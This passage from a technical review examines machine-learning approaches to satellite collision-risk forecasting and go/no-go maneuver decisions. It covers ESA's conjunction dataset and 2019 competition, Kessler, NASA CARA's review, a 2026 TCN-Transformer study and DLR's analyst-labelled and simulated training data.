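| 2.4 | 600 m | 2,400 m | 0.03 m² | 80 | −4.10 | +0.43 |
| 0.6 | 1,140 m | 300 m | 0.03 m² | 0.0004 | −9.40 | not used |

A model that forecasts the final risk would receive the first five rows as input. The last row arrives too late for most maneuvers and supplies the label.

The Pc falls by a factor of 200,000 between the last two rows. To help a model handle such a range, researchers take the logarithm of the Pc, which turns each factor of ten into a step of one. Zero has no logarithm, so they also have to set a minimum value. In ESA's data, 9,505 of the 15,321 events end with a logarithm of −30 or below, which for practical purposes means no risk.

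Merz and Martinez Heras (2021), in *Workshop on Collision Avoidance Challenge Results*, point out that the logarithm treats an error from −26 to −23 as equal to one from −6 to −3, although only the second could matter to an operator. One remedy is clipping, which replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Uriot and colleagues clipped predictions at −6.001, just under the −6 at which they began to count an event as high-risk. A prediction of −9.40 for the invented event would become −6.001, as would a prediction of −30.

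The trend column is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms so far. With t for the time of each message and x for its value:

slope = Σ(t − mean t)(x − mean x) / Σ(t − mean t)²

Tok and colleagues add slopes of this kind for Pc, miss distance, relative position and relative speed. Each slope must use only the current row and earlier ones. If the calculation included the last message, the model would receive part of what it is supposed to predict, and its test scores would be far better than its performance in service.

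The gaps between messages in the table run from 0.3 to 1.8 days. Real gaps are irregular too, and Caldas, Soares and colleagues (2021) tried to predict them in *Conjunction Data Messages behave as a Poisson Process*. They assumed that messages arrive at random around a steady average rate, and estimated each event's rate from its own messages and from what was typical of other events. On 50,000 test events, their forecast of the next arrival was wrong by 3.6 hours on average, compared with 6.3 hours for a forecast that the next gap would equal the last one. Because the gaps vary, a model needs the times of the messages as well as their order, or a jump over 0.3 days will look the same as a jump over 1.8.

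A new message may also contain little new information. Often the satellite has been well observed but the debris has not, according to *Spacecraft Collision Risk Assessment with Probabilistic Programming* (Acciarini, Metz and colleagues, 2020). Three rows with a steady Pc may all be based on one old radar pass. The columns that give the number of observations and the date of the last one help a model detect this.

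Some fields are blank, like the fragment's radar cross-section in the first two rows. Researchers can fill the blanks with typical values or use software that can handle them. Uriot and colleagues left the blanks to LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A blank may also be informative, because sensors have probably observed an object with missing data poorly.

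Most researchers also reduce the number of columns. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Pérez Hernández, Lubián-Arenillas and colleagues, 2022) used the records of Spain's space surveillance center. It reduced 42 covariance entries, 21 for each object, to two numbers that describe the size of the probability cloud on the encounter plane. Its model used 19 features, compared with 44 for Tok and colleagues. To help choose their features, Tok and colleagues changed one input at a time by 1% and found that the covariance changed by 30% to 68%. This test does not show which real errors matter most, because 1% of a position coordinate can be 70 km, far more than any normal tracking error.

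### What ESA released, and what it held back

The public dataset contains 199,082 conjunction data messages that ESA received between 2015 and 2019. Merz and Martinez Heras call it the first public release of a large set of these messages. By 2021, ESA held records of more than 250,000 close approaches, so outsiders have only a small part of the data the agency could train on.

Before the release, ESA's staff kept only events whose Pc could have exceeded 1 in 10¹⁵ under the least favorable scaling of the covariance. They also removed approaches between satellites of the same constellation, and obvious errors such as a relative speed of zero. Few of the remaining events were dangerous by the last message:

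| Final Pc of at least | Events | Share of all 15,321 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 131 | 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | 515 | 3.4% |

Thirty examples are too few to train most models, so Uriot and colleagues set the threshold for "high-risk" at a collision probability of 1 in a million. Tok and colleagues use the same threshold. A model trained with it learns to recognize events up to a hundred times less risky than those for which most operators would move a satellite. The model can also be highly accurate without identifying any high-risk events, since a program that called every event low-risk would be right 96.6% of the time.

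Collisions are even rarer. If each of the 30 riskiest events had a Pc as high as 1 in 1,000, the expected number of collisions among them would still be only 0.03. A model trained on a real dataset of this size therefore cannot learn what the messages before a collision look like.

ESA also anonymized the data by replacing dates with the time remaining to TCA, giving positions and velocities relative to its own satellite, and substituting numbers for mission names. *Kessler* (Acciarini, Pinto and colleagues) notes that the objects' identities were removed too. Researchers therefore cannot compare an event with independent tracking or tell whether the same piece of debris appears in several events. The solar columns indicate only roughly when an event happened.

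ESA needed permission to publish even this version. Much of the tracking comes from the US Space Surveillance Network, and ESA's *Collision Avoidance Challenge dataset* (2021) acknowledges an agreement that allowed publication. Acciarini and colleagues say that space agencies are reluctant to share such data for security reasons. The Spanish center's collection, with 2.5 million messages on 160,000 events, is about ten times as large as ESA's public one, but it is private, so other groups cannot check results based on it.

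### The last message as the label

Most studies take the label from the final message, because every event has one and no extra labelling is needed. The model learns to forecast what the tracking service will calculate later. This forecast is useful to an operator who has to decide two days ahead, but the final Pc is still an estimate. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) describes Pc values as often unreliable because observations are limited. If the service's covariances are regularly too small, a model trained on them will reproduce the error, and testing it against other final messages will score that error as correct.

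In some of ESA's training events, the last and best available message came days before the time of closest approach (TCA). ESA warns against treating a risk computed seven days ahead as a good approximation of the risk at the encounter. The test events, however, all have a message from the final day before TCA.

Researchers also choose different versions of this label. Tok and colleagues predict the Pc in the next message instead of the last. After two messages of the invented event, their target would be −5.00, while the target for a model of the final risk would be −9.40. Pérez Hernández and colleagues predict only whether the risk level in the last message will be higher, lower or the same. In a separate experiment, they trained a network to correct predicted positions, treating the position in the last message as the truth.

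Taking the logarithm of this label can hide the danger an operator cares about. Suppose that 100 events look alike two days ahead, that 99 of them end with a Pc of 1 in 10 billion, and that the other ends with 8 in 1,000. The average final Pc is 8 in 100,000, close to the usual threshold for a maneuver. The average logarithm is −9.92, or a Pc of about 1 in 8 billion. A model trained to minimize squared error on the logarithms would predict −9.92 for all 100, and an operator who read that as the collision risk would dismiss them all. A model that predicts a range of outcomes, with a probability for each, would avoid this.

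### An analyst's decision as the label

Merz and Martinez Heras list "mimic past decisions" among the possible aims for a model. A model trained on go/no-go labels learns an analyst's whole policy, including how much risk the analyst tolerates and how they treat doubtful data. An operator may want this if its procedure works well. But the model cannot learn from these labels whether a decision was right. Analysts also disagree, so it matters whose decisions the model copies.

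Analysts often know things that the messages leave out. Suppose an analyst decides not to maneuver a satellite because the other operator has promised by phone to move. The training data will include the high Pc and the label "no-go" but not the call, so a model may learn that such a Pc is tolerable. Adding columns for fuel, planned maneuvers and agreements with other operators would help, but a standard CDM doesn't fully record these.

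Past decisions also include very few maneuvers. ESA's *Collision Avoidance Challenge* reports about two alerts per satellite per week that need an analyst's attention, and a little more than one avoidance maneuver per satellite per year. At one maneuver per satellite per year, a fleet of 15 satellites would take almost seven years to produce 100 examples. Researchers can instead ask analysts to judge selected events, as Ravi and colleagues did at DLR, but that takes time from people who already have too many alerts.

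### Simulated encounters with a known result

In a simulation, the programmer knows exactly how close the objects came, so the label can be the true result. The model can then learn how messages relate to actual misses and collisions, which it cannot learn from either of the other labels.

Acciarini and colleagues built such a simulator with probabilistic programming, a way of writing a simulation so that it can also run in reverse, from observations to their likely causes. To create an event, the program

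1. draws two objects and their orbits at random, following the mix of objects in US and ESA catalogs;
2. calculates their true paths for seven days;
3. starts a series of messages if the objects come within 5 km of each other;
4. simulates observations of both objects, with errors;
5. calculates many slightly different paths from each observation to TCA, and writes a CDM from their average and spread.

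The researchers adjusted the observation errors until the spread at the time of closest approach resembled the spread in ESA's public data. In the 2020 version, they judged the match by eye. The later *Kessler* software also matches the timing of observations to ESA's records.

In one reverse run, the program took the first message of a simulated event and tried 70,000 possible pairs of orbits. The message narrowed down the size, shape and tilt of the two orbits, but did little to narrow down the other three quantities that define an orbit. Because the message came from the simulator itself, the test showed that the method works but not that the simulated messages are realistic.

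There are good reasons to doubt that the simulated messages are realistic enough. The simulator calculates orbits with SGP4, a fast, low-precision method, and the researchers matched only part of each message to real data. The covariances are a less obvious problem. If a program uses the same physics for the true path and the forecasts, and draws its observation errors from the distribution it assumes, its covariances will be roughly correct by construction. Real covariances can be wrong because of a badly calibrated radar, a solar storm or a satellite that has moved. A model trained only on the simulation would have no reason to learn the distrust that analysts bring to real messages. Programmers can add such faults to the simulation, but only those they anticipate.

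Simulation doesn't automatically solve the shortage of collisions either. If simulated close approaches are spread evenly over a disk 5 km in radius and the two objects have a combined radius of 10 m, only (10/5,000)², or 1 in 250,000, will end in a collision. To get thousands of collisions, researchers have to steer simulated objects toward each other. The model then trains on data in which collisions are common, so someone must correct its probabilities before anyone uses them.

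### The events that maneuvers erase

Once a satellite moves, later messages describe its new path. Uriot and colleagues therefore deleted all messages from before a maneuver, and they acknowledge that removing events that needed a maneuver reduced the number of high-risk examples. The loss may be large, since ten satellites would make 50 maneuvers in five years if each made one a year, and only 30 events with a final Pc above 1 in 10,000 remain in the dataset.

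The missing events also differ from those that stayed, because skilled analysts tend to maneuver when the risk is less likely to fade. Suppose 100 conjunctions exceed an operator's threshold two days ahead, and the risk would fade in 60 of them if nobody acted. The analysts maneuver for 50, including only 15 in which the risk would have faded. The other 50 stay in the data, and the risk fades in 45 of those. A model trained on the remaining events learns that high risks fade 90% of the time instead of 60%. If the operator then let the model make the decisions, the model would maneuver too rarely.

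More data of the same kind would not correct this. But operators could save the trajectory the satellite would have followed without the maneuver, propagate it to TCA, and compare it with later tracking of the debris. This would give an estimate of what the final Pc would have been, though it would seldom establish whether the objects would have collided. Differences between operators also help, because an operator that tolerates more risk will not maneuver in some events where another would. This comparison may not be possible for the highest-risk events, because nearly all operators maneuver in them.

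The problem affects the three labels differently. After a maneuver, we can't observe what the final Pc would have been without it, but the analyst's "go" decision is still on record. A simulator can run the same encounter with and without the maneuver.

### Data that go out of date

Using a model to make predictions assumes that future messages will resemble those it was trained on. Solar activity declined over most of the period from 2015 to 2019, so ESA's data contain relatively few events affected by the atmosphere expanding when the Sun is active. Even so, Uriot and colleagues examined a large set of models and found that the sunspot number ranked 18th of 100 features by usefulness.

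Better sensors also change the data. In the invented event, the fragment's uncertainty falls to 2,400 m at 2.4 days before TCA. With better radar, it might reach that level at four days, and the Pc would rise and fall earlier. A model trained on the older data could then mistake a risk near its peak for one that was still growing. New sensors also detect smaller debris, which adds kinds of events that the older records lack.

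More of the objects a satellite might hit can now maneuver too. The winning team in ESA's competition improved its score by treating the risk as low whenever the catalog listed the other object as a payload (a satellite, working or dead). Uriot and colleagues don't explain why this helped. Other operators may have been moving their satellites out of the way. If so, the rule could fail badly once both operators rely on it.

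To see whether the data changed over time, Pérez Hernández and colleagues trained on messages from before March 1, 2021 and tested on later ones. The data had changed, with messages followed by a rise in risk level making up 14.5% of the 1.82 million they describe as their dataset but 26% of the test messages.

When the model predicted a fall in risk level, it was right 78% of the time in training but only 7% of the time in the test, largely because real falls were much rarer in the test. For training, the researchers had copied the rare examples until rises, falls and unchanged levels were equally common, whereas real falls made up only 1.3% of the test messages. The model wrongly predicted a fall for about 12% of the other messages in training and about 15% in the test. Even if its error rates had not changed, only about 8% of the falls it predicted in the test would have been real. The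 paper tells operators that they can trust a predicted fall, even though 93% of those predictions were wrong in the test. It cites a figure of 86%, which is the recall, the share of real falls that the model caught.

A useful test set should keep the real proportions of common and rare events. For its competition, ESA instead chose test events by hand to include more high-risk ones, which made up 7% of the test set and less than 3% of the training set. This gives a better measure of recall, but precision on the test set will not match precision in daily work.

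All messages about one event must also stay on the same side of the split, since neighboring messages are nearly identical. Tok and colleagues did this with their 1,075 events, but only 16 risky ones ended up in the test set, so each miss lowers recall by about six percentage points. Splitting by event alone still mixes old and new data, so a model can pass without being tested on an unfamiliar year. To reveal changes over time, researchers should train on earlier years, test on later ones, and report stormy periods separately. Holding out whole missions would show whether a model works for a satellite that wasn't in its training data. Uriot and colleagues found that the data differed noticeably between missions and recommended taking this into account in future splits. ESA's anonymized public data includes mission numbers, so anyone can hold out missions, but it omits dates, so only ESA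 can properly test a model on later years.

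## Forecasting how a collision risk will change

In the invented event, the latest message two days before the rocket fragment's closest approach gives a Pc of 80 in a million. That is just under the usual threshold, and the Pc has been rising for four days. The analyst must decide now, but would rather know the Pc in the final message, which is below one in a billion. A model that predicted this drop would let the team avoid a maneuver. If the risk were going to rise instead, an early forecast would give the team more time to plan. Forecasting models estimate a later Pc, miss distance or uncertainty, and a person still decides what to do.

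### How an LSTM reads successive messages

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed list of numbers, but a conjunction in ESA's public data can have anything from one to 23 messages. A recurrent network gets around this by processing one message at a time and carrying a set of numbers, its memory, from each message to the next. Researchers in this field mostly use a type called long short-term memory (LSTM). For each new message, an LSTM

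1. combines the message's values with its own previous output;
2. computes a forget gate for each number in memory, which sets how much of the old value to keep;
3. computes a candidate value, and an input gate that sets how much of the candidate to add;
4. computes an output gate, which sets how much of the updated memory to pass on.

Every gate is a number between 0 and 1. With x for the message and h for the previous output, the calculation is

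gate = S(w·x + u·h + b)

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

output = output gate × tanh(new memory)

S maps any number into the range 0 to 1, and tanh into the range −1 to 1. Training sets the weights w, u and b, which differ for each gate.

Suppose one of the memory numbers happens to track how steadily the fragment's Pc has risen, and stands at 0.4 after three messages. The fourth message confirms the rise. With a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0.6, the new value is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66. If the fifth message only repeats old tracking, a well-trained network might compute an input gate of 0.05 and a forget gate of 0.95. With the same candidate, the memory then barely moves, to 0.657. (Nobody assigns meanings to the memory numbers in a real network, and they are rarely this easy to interpret.)

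A final layer turns the output into a forecast. During training, software compares each forecast with the value that followed, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands of events.

In principle, an LSTM can distinguish a Pc that climbed steadily from one that jumped, even if the latest messages are identical. ESA's 2019 competition was the first large public test of whether using this history improves forecasts.

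### ESA's 2019 competition

In a two-month competition open to anyone, 96 teams (97 by another count in the same paper) submitted 862 entries predicting the final Pc of close approaches involving ESA's satellites. For each test event, Uriot and colleagues supplied only the messages from at least two days before TCA. Entrants had to predict the Pc in the last message, which had to come from the final day before TCA. Only 216 of the 515 high-risk events, those with a final Pc of at least 1 in a million, met these conditions. The organizers put 150 of them in the test set, alongside 2,017 low-risk events, and left 66 for training.

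They scored each entry with a single number, and lower was better:

L = MSE / F₂, where F₂ = 5pq / (4p + q)

MSE is the mean squared error in the logarithm of the Pc, calculated only over events that ended high-risk. In F₂, p is precision and q is recall, both for high-risk events rather than actual collisions, and recall is weighted more heavily. The fragment's event would end low-risk, so a wrong forecast of 80 in a million would lower p but not affect the MSE.

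The organizers compared the entries with two simple forecasts. One gave every event a Pc of 1 in 100,000 and scored 2.5, and only 38 teams did better. The other used the latest known Pc, or "low" if that Pc was below 1 in a million. It scored 0.694, and 12 teams beat it.

| Forecast | Score L | MSE | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest Pc | 0.694 | 0.513 | 0.739 |
| First place | 0.556 | 0.407 | 0.733 |
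| Second place | 0.571 | 0.437 | 0.765 |
| Third place | 0.585 | 0.441 | 0.753 |

The winner scored 20% better than the simple forecast, which repeats the latest value. All of the improvement came from a lower MSE on high-risk events. The square root of the MSE corresponds to an error in Pc of a factor of about 4.3 for the winner and about 5.2 for the simple forecast. The winner was slightly worse at separating high-risk from low-risk events, which matters more to an analyst.

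The winning entry used hand-written rules rather than a learned model. The team had first tried random forests (large collections of decision trees) and automated model-building, but these scored between 0.83 and 1.0, worse than the simple forecast. The main rule reclassified events as high-risk if their latest Pc was between about 1 in 20 million and 1 in a million. Other rules lowered the forecast for small satellites and for miss distances above 30 km, and the team finished with a manual adjustment. Of the 22 teams that answered a survey afterwards, 30%, including the winners, said they had used trial and error to find out which test events were high-risk.

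The third-placed team did use an LSTM. Its training data contained only 23 events that had looked low-risk at the cutoff but ended high-risk, far too few for an ordinary classifier. The team therefore trained two copies of one network to judge whether two events were similar, which turns a few examples into many pairs. The network's inputs were the latest values and a few summary figures, such as the average Pc so far, so it made little use of the order of the messages. In the survey, 65% of teams said they had treated the problem as static.

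### Why the latest risk is so hard to beat

Suppose each collision probability were exactly right, given the information available when it was calculated. A thousand events at 1 in 10 million would then produce 0.0001 collisions on average. If more than 100 of them later reached 1 in a million, those alone would produce more collisions than that. So at most a tenth of the thousand can rise tenfold, and for an event well below the threshold, the best guess is nearly always that it will stay there. Most risks do fall, but the few that rise offset them, so the average probability stays the same. A model can improve on that guess only near the threshold or where the reported probabilities are systematically wrong.

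This also explains why the winning rules did worse on other splits of the data. High-risk events were unusually common in the test set, so classifying borderline events as high-risk raised the score. When Uriot and colleagues applied the same rules to 505 random splits, in which only about 2% of events ended high-risk, the F₂ was 0.516, 14% below that of repeating the latest Pc.

The other part of the answer is tracking data that arrives after the cutoff. All ten leading teams missed the same 11 high-risk events, and in each of them the Pc had jumped from very low to very high with no visible trend beforehand. The cause of such jumps is clearer in a 2021 conference paper by Metz, Letizia and Simon, which used ESA's internal data without anonymization. *Implementation and Comparison of Data-Based Methods for Collision Avoidance in Satellite Operations* examined events for which both an LSTM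 and a random forest had badly overestimated the final uncertainty. These events all had the same history. Sensors observed the debris once, which started the event. For days afterwards, the messages contained new data only about ESA's own satellite, so the uncertainty about the debris stayed flat. Then, after the cutoff, a sensor observed the debris again and the uncertainty fell sharply.

Only 49% of the messages in that collection contain new tracking data on the other object, and the message that matters depends on when a radar next observes the debris and what it measures. An LSTM cannot extract that information from earlier messages, no matter how well it retains them.

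Metz and colleagues also found that history and extra columns improved the forecasts only slightly. When the inputs included the latest uncertainty, the random forest relied on it almost entirely. An LSTM given only past values of the uncertainty did about as well as the forest given all the columns, and both had an along-track error of about 6,560 m.

Uriot and colleagues eventually found a gain from machine learning. They trained LightGBM models to predict the change in risk from the latest message alone. On the official split, only one of 5,000 models beat the simple forecast's score in both training and testing. On the 505 random splits, the models' average F₂ was 0.607, compared with 0.600 for repeating the latest Pc. The difference is statistically solid, and Uriot and colleagues say a gain of 1% could be "transformative" for assets worth millions.

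That is hard to reconcile with how small the effect is. Each of those test sets had about 43 high-risk events. A forecaster that caught 30 of them with 48 false alarms would have an F₂ of 0.60. Reducing the false alarms to 45 would raise its score to 0.607, a change an analyst would hardly notice. The models were deliberately simple, though, so the result shows that there is something to learn but not how much.

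### Kessler forecasts the whole message

Some ESA staff then worked with university researchers on a different kind of forecast. In *Towards Automated Satellite Conjunction Management with Bayesian Deep Learning*, Pinto, Metz and colleagues (2020) argued that an analyst has no reason to trust a neural network that outputs only "high-risk", because nobody can trace that label to physical quantities. Their LSTM instead predicts the contents of the next CDM, including positions, covariances and the message's arrival time. An analyst can inspect these values and put them through the standard Pc formula. The model also trains on every message, so it depends less on the rare high-risk events.

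The network became part of Kessler, the open-source library whose simulator generates artificial messages. In training, the network receives messages 1, 2 and 3 of an event and is trained to predict messages 2, 3 and 4. In use, it can predict only the next message, or it can continue to TCA by adding each prediction to its input, the way a language model writes a sentence one word at a time. The longer forecast is less reliable because an early error affects every later prediction.

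The "Bayesian" part of the method produces a range of predictions. An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights and gives one prediction. A fully Bayesian network would have a probability distribution over possible weights, which takes too much computation, so Pinto and colleagues used an approximation called Monte Carlo dropout. The software makes 50 predictions, each with a different random 20% of the network's units switched off. The more these predictions differ, the more uncertain the forecast is.

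The scatter in the predictions mainly reflects uncertainty about the network's weights, so the 50 versions can agree closely on a prediction that data from the next radar pass will contradict. Pinto and colleagues do not report how often the true value fell inside the predicted range, which an analyst would need to know before relying on that range.

The cleaned version of ESA's public data contained 11,387 events, and the network predicted 52 values for each message. With every value put on a common scale, its reported mean squared error was 0.142, compared with 0.243 for repeating the previous message. This is a far larger gain than anyone achieved on risk in the competition, but the comparison is easier. One of the 52 values is the time left to TCA, which is always wrong in a repeated message. The average also gives every value equal weight, including many that hardly affect the Pc, and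 there is no separate result for the Pc or for high-risk events.

The most practical output for an analyst may be the next message's arrival time, which helps in deciding whether to wait for it before the deadline. Caldas and colleagues tested a simpler statistical model that forecasts only arrivals. When it estimated an 80% to 85% chance that another message would arrive in time, one did in 90% of cases, so its estimates were cautious. But about half of all messages contain no new tracking of the other object, so an analyst who waits may learn nothing.

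Metz and colleagues forecast the debris's position uncertainty and combined it with the latest predicted position to calculate the final Pc. With a threshold of 1 in a million, this method identified 72 of 95 high-risk events and raised 35 false alarms. They did not test the latest Pc on the same events, so the forecast's contribution is unknown. They also used the final values for ESA's satellite, assuming that an operator knows its own orbit well, which made the task somewhat easier than it would be in practice.

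Their method can also give a range for the Pc. For most high-risk events, the lower end of that range was effectively zero. That is a reasonable forecast, since new tracking could confirm the risk or rule it out, but an analyst facing a deadline already knows this.

### NASA's review of its own research

NASA's CARA team asked whether messages from early in an event could make the risk assessment more certain, and whether they could support an earlier decision. In their 2025 review of that research, Mashiku and colleagues describe work on about 450,000 records from 2015 to 2018. The total is misleading, since high-risk events usually had fewer than seven messages, and events with a predicted radial miss under 5 km had fewer than four, which gives an LSTM little earlier data to use.

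The team tried several methods of increasing complexity. Clustering programs, which sort unlabelled events into groups, showed that some quantities vary together but gave no usable measure of risk. A fuzzy inference system, which applies "if-then" rules with partial degrees of truth, was not reliable enough. A deep neural network did better on 1,000 simulated encounters. Its outputs correlated at 0.96 with the right answers when it received the Pc, the miss distance in standard deviations and an angle describing the orbits, and at 0.93 when it received the Pc alone.

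On real data, a small neural network identified every event with a Pc above 1 in 100 million and was right 94.4% of the time overall. Mashiku and colleagues call the improvement over ordinary Pc thresholds "extremely marginal". An analyst using the network would get nearly the same list of events as one using a threshold, but would know less about why each event was on it.

The LSTM instead predicted the miss distance at TCA. In a data set of 782 events, 27 of them high-risk, its forecasts came 1.8 days ahead on average, close to the usual decision point. They were wrong by 211 m on average and by 2,480 m at worst. The errors were largest for events whose predicted miss distance had already fluctuated from one message to the next, which are the events where an analyst most needs help.

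Whether an error of 211 m is acceptable depends on its direction. For the fragment with uncertainties of 30 m and 300 m on the two axes of the encounter plane, moving the prediction 211 m from a direct hit lowers the Pc by about a fifth along the longer axis, but by a factor of more than ten billion along the shorter one. A forecast of total miss distance does not distinguish between these cases, so it is not enough to decide whether to maneuver, though it could help an analyst choose which events to examine first. The review does not report the error from assuming that the latest miss distance will stay the same, so it is unclear whether the network improved on that.

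Mashiku and colleagues conclude that "fully automated AI/ML decision systems are not currently viable for operational risk assessment". In an earlier abstract for the same review, they wrote more bluntly that the methods tried so far "have not shown promise". In the full paper, they are more hopeful about combining physics with small learned components, and about using models to pick out the events that deserve an analyst's attention. Other recent reviews describe a similar role. *Space AI* (2025) finds data-driven methods most useful for ranking alerts and reducing false urgency. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) describes both Kessler and NASA's classifiers as aids that do not replace human oversight.

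### How far NASA's conclusion reaches

The evidence supports the verdict well for the models that NASA built, but less well for machine learning in general. The records end in 2018, before the largest constellations existed, and NASA now holds many more. CARA's screenings had produced more than 11 million messages by June 2024, about 25 times as many as the research used. A larger collection would contain more high-risk events, and a shortage of those was the main problem the review reported with its LSTM.

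The range of methods was limited too. The review says the team did not extensively explore reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and seeing the results. It reports no tests of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The methods were also tested on different tasks. The deep network judged simulated encounters, the small classifier sorted real ones, and the LSTM estimated a distance, so their results cannot be combined into one measurement of how well a machine decides.

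Some of the objections would still apply with newer data and better networks. Mashiku and colleagues point out that future tracking updates are nearly impossible to predict deterministically, because they depend on more than physics, and that routine maneuvers by other satellites are hard to model. Competitors in ESA's challenge also had trouble predicting tracking updates, though they used different data and methods. A bigger model may estimate the odds of a late jump in risk more accurately, but it still can't provide the debris's actual position before a sensor measures it.

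### The 2026 TCN-Transformer study

The most recent test, which Tok and colleagues at TÜBİTAK UZAY published in September 2026, uses a newer kind of network to predict the Pc in the next CDM. The first part, a temporal convolutional network (TCN), slides small filters along the series, so that each output combines a message with several earlier ones and picks up short-term changes. The second part, a transformer, then scores each message and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 0, 1 and 2, for example, become weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so a recent message with good tracking can count for much more than an imprecise early one.

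The researchers trained the model on 856 events, used 86 to monitor training, and tested it on 133. With a threshold of 1 in a million, it caught 13 of the 16 risky events and raised five false alarms among the other 117, giving a recall of 81% and a precision of 72%. With only 16 risky events, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 93%. When every prediction is counted separately, the model caught 130 of 153 risky messages, but these came from the same few events and so add less evidence than 153 independent cases would.

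The F₂ of 0.79 is not comparable with the leading scores in ESA's competition, which were all lower, because ESA's teams had to predict at least a day ahead, across the period in which most late surprises occur. Collision risk changes much less in the eight hours or so between messages, so repeating the latest Pc should be an even stronger forecast in Tok and colleagues' test. They do not report how that forecast would have scored on their 133 events, and without that figure their results cannot show that the network learned anything useful about how risk changes.

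The individual predictions also look less reassuring at the level where operators act. The paper lists 15 examples, of which three had a true Pc above 1 in 10,000:

| Event | True Pc in the next message | Predicted Pc |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | 12.2 in 10,000 | 1.96 in 10,000 |
| 129 | 4.43 in 10,000 | 7.66 in 10,000 |
| 142 | 1.23 in 10,000 | 0.195 in 10,000 |

Two of the three predictions are too low by a factor of about six. Tok and colleagues call these errors slight and say the predictions stay within the same risk regime. The predictions do stay within it at their threshold of 1 in a million, but at the usual maneuver threshold, the error changes the decision for event 142 from "go" to "no-go".

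An analyst could still use such a model as an early alert. If it forecasts that the risk will rise, the team can start planning a maneuver perhaps eight hours sooner, which matters most for satellites with electric propulsion. Relying on a forecast that the risk will fall is more dangerous, because an analyst who stops preparing loses those hours if the forecast is wrong. The study does not justify cancelling preparations on the basis of such a forecast.

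It is also unclear whether a transformer is the right tool. *Robust classification with belief functions and deep learning* (Sanchez, 2024) compared five methods for classifying conjunctions, including transformers, on simulated and real messages. LightGBM, the same decision-tree software that Uriot and colleagues used, looked the most promising. A thousand or so events give a larger network little data to learn from.

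### Forecasting where better tracking is needed

If late tracking causes most of the surprises, an analyst may gain more from requesting tracking early than from guessing what it will show. Tracking capacity is limited, so it is useful to forecast which objects will still be poorly tracked when the decision is due. Slingshot Aerospace, an American company that provides conjunction services to satellite operators, built a model for this and tested it on messages for OneWeb's communications satellites. *Contextual Predictive Model for Early Identification of High-Covariance Conjunctions*, by Olson, Reid and colleagues, describes the results.

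Five days before TCA, the model estimates the chance that an event's largest position uncertainty will still exceed 1 km one day before TCA. It uses LightGBM, and its inputs are the current uncertainty, the number of observations, and the other object's size, type and orbit. The researchers used data on about 590,000 events, training the model on those from June to November 2023 and testing it on those from January to June 2024. They then compared it with simpler methods of allocating a fixed number of daily tracking requests. They counted a request as useful if the object would otherwise have stayed poorly tracked.

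| How to choose objects for extra tracking | Useful requests out of 20 | Useful requests out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Largest uncertainty at five days | 13.6 | 55.6 |
| Model with uncertainty and number of observations | 15.0 | 57.2 |
| Full model | 16.8 | 61.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from the simple rule of choosing the largest uncertainties. The full model adds about three useful requests a day when 20 are available, and about six when 80 are available. The gain is modest, but it is over a sensible baseline and on a large dataset from a later period, which few forecasting studies in this field can match. The approach also avoids part of NASA's objection, because estimating whether a future observation will be needed doesn't require knowing what it will reveal.

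A wrong forecast also does little harm, since it either wastes a radar or telescope request or leaves the analyst with the same poor data they would have had anyway. But the study did not include ordering the extra tracking, so it does not show how many maneuver decisions would change. Some poorly tracked objects also have no realistic chance of hitting the satellite. An operator would do better to request tracking for objects that are likely to remain poorly tracked and whose maximum Pc, the highest value that better data could produce, is above the maneuver threshold.

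## Models that make the go/no-go decision

A forecasting model leaves the decision to an analyst, while a classifier makes the decision, or at least proposes one, by outputting "go" or "no-go" based on the messages. The obvious training data are past decisions. *Artificial intelligence is learning how to dodge space junk in orbit*, a Space.com article, reported on early trials at ESA. Rolf Densing, the agency's director of operations, said that AI had in many cases replicated the decision process and correctly identified the events that needed a maneuver. Tim Flohrer, the head of ESA's Space Debris Office, pointed to the main difficulty, which was that standard algorithms train on huge data sets and ESA had carried out few maneuvers. Researchers at DLR have tried to get around this shortage, first by asking analysts for more decisions and later by simulating encounters.

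### Training on 200 analyst decisions

*AI for Collision Avoidance* (Ravi, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) describes decisions collected from analysts at the German Space Operations Center, which DLR runs. For each event, analysts chose go or no-go and filled in a form naming the features behind their choice. Several analysts judged the same events, and some reached opposite conclusions from the same message. Training a model requires one answer per event, so someone has to settle these disagreements first.

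The first models were a proof of concept. By the end of 2023, Ravi and colleagues had labels for 200 events and trained three kinds of model on them. A nearest-neighbor model finds the most similar past events and uses their most common label. A support-vector machine separates go from no-go events with the widest possible gap. The third was a long short-term memory (LSTM) neural network.

In their 2025 paper, Ravi and colleagues say the earlier study demonstrated the potential of LSTMs for go/no-go decisions. They also report that Pc ranked only 14th of 16 features by importance to the model, although analysts generally put it at or near the top. The choice of events probably explains much of this. All 200 had a Pc close to 1 in 10,000, so Pc varied too little to help much in separating go from no-go. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how useful Pc is for sorting ordinary events.

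Two hundred events are also too few to measure a model's accuracy well. If the researchers set aside a fifth of them for testing and a model got 32 of those 40 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

The group first planned to keep using analysts' decisions. An early abstract of the 2025 paper by Ravi and colleagues describes retraining the same LSTM with the features that analysts in the five-organization survey considered important, then checking how well it matched their decisions. For the finished paper, the group used labels from simulated outcomes instead, because labeling thousands of events would have been tedious and slow for the analysts. The 2025 model therefore learned to predict how close two objects would come rather than what an analyst would decide.

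### Eight thousand simulated encounters

Mashiku and colleagues point out in the abstract of NASA's review that, without a data set of real collisions, developers must simulate encounters or redefine what counts as dangerous. DLR's researchers did both. They simulated 8,000 events and classed those in which the objects pass within 50 m of each other as collisions. These make up half of the events, and the rest are misses, in which the objects pass between 50 and 500 m apart.

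Ravi and colleagues began each event at the end, by fixing where both objects would be at TCA. The program then

1. runs both orbits backward to 65 hours before TCA;
2. simulates observations from 25 radars around the world, in bursts of 120 with one observation per second, and gives each a random error with a standard deviation of 15 m;
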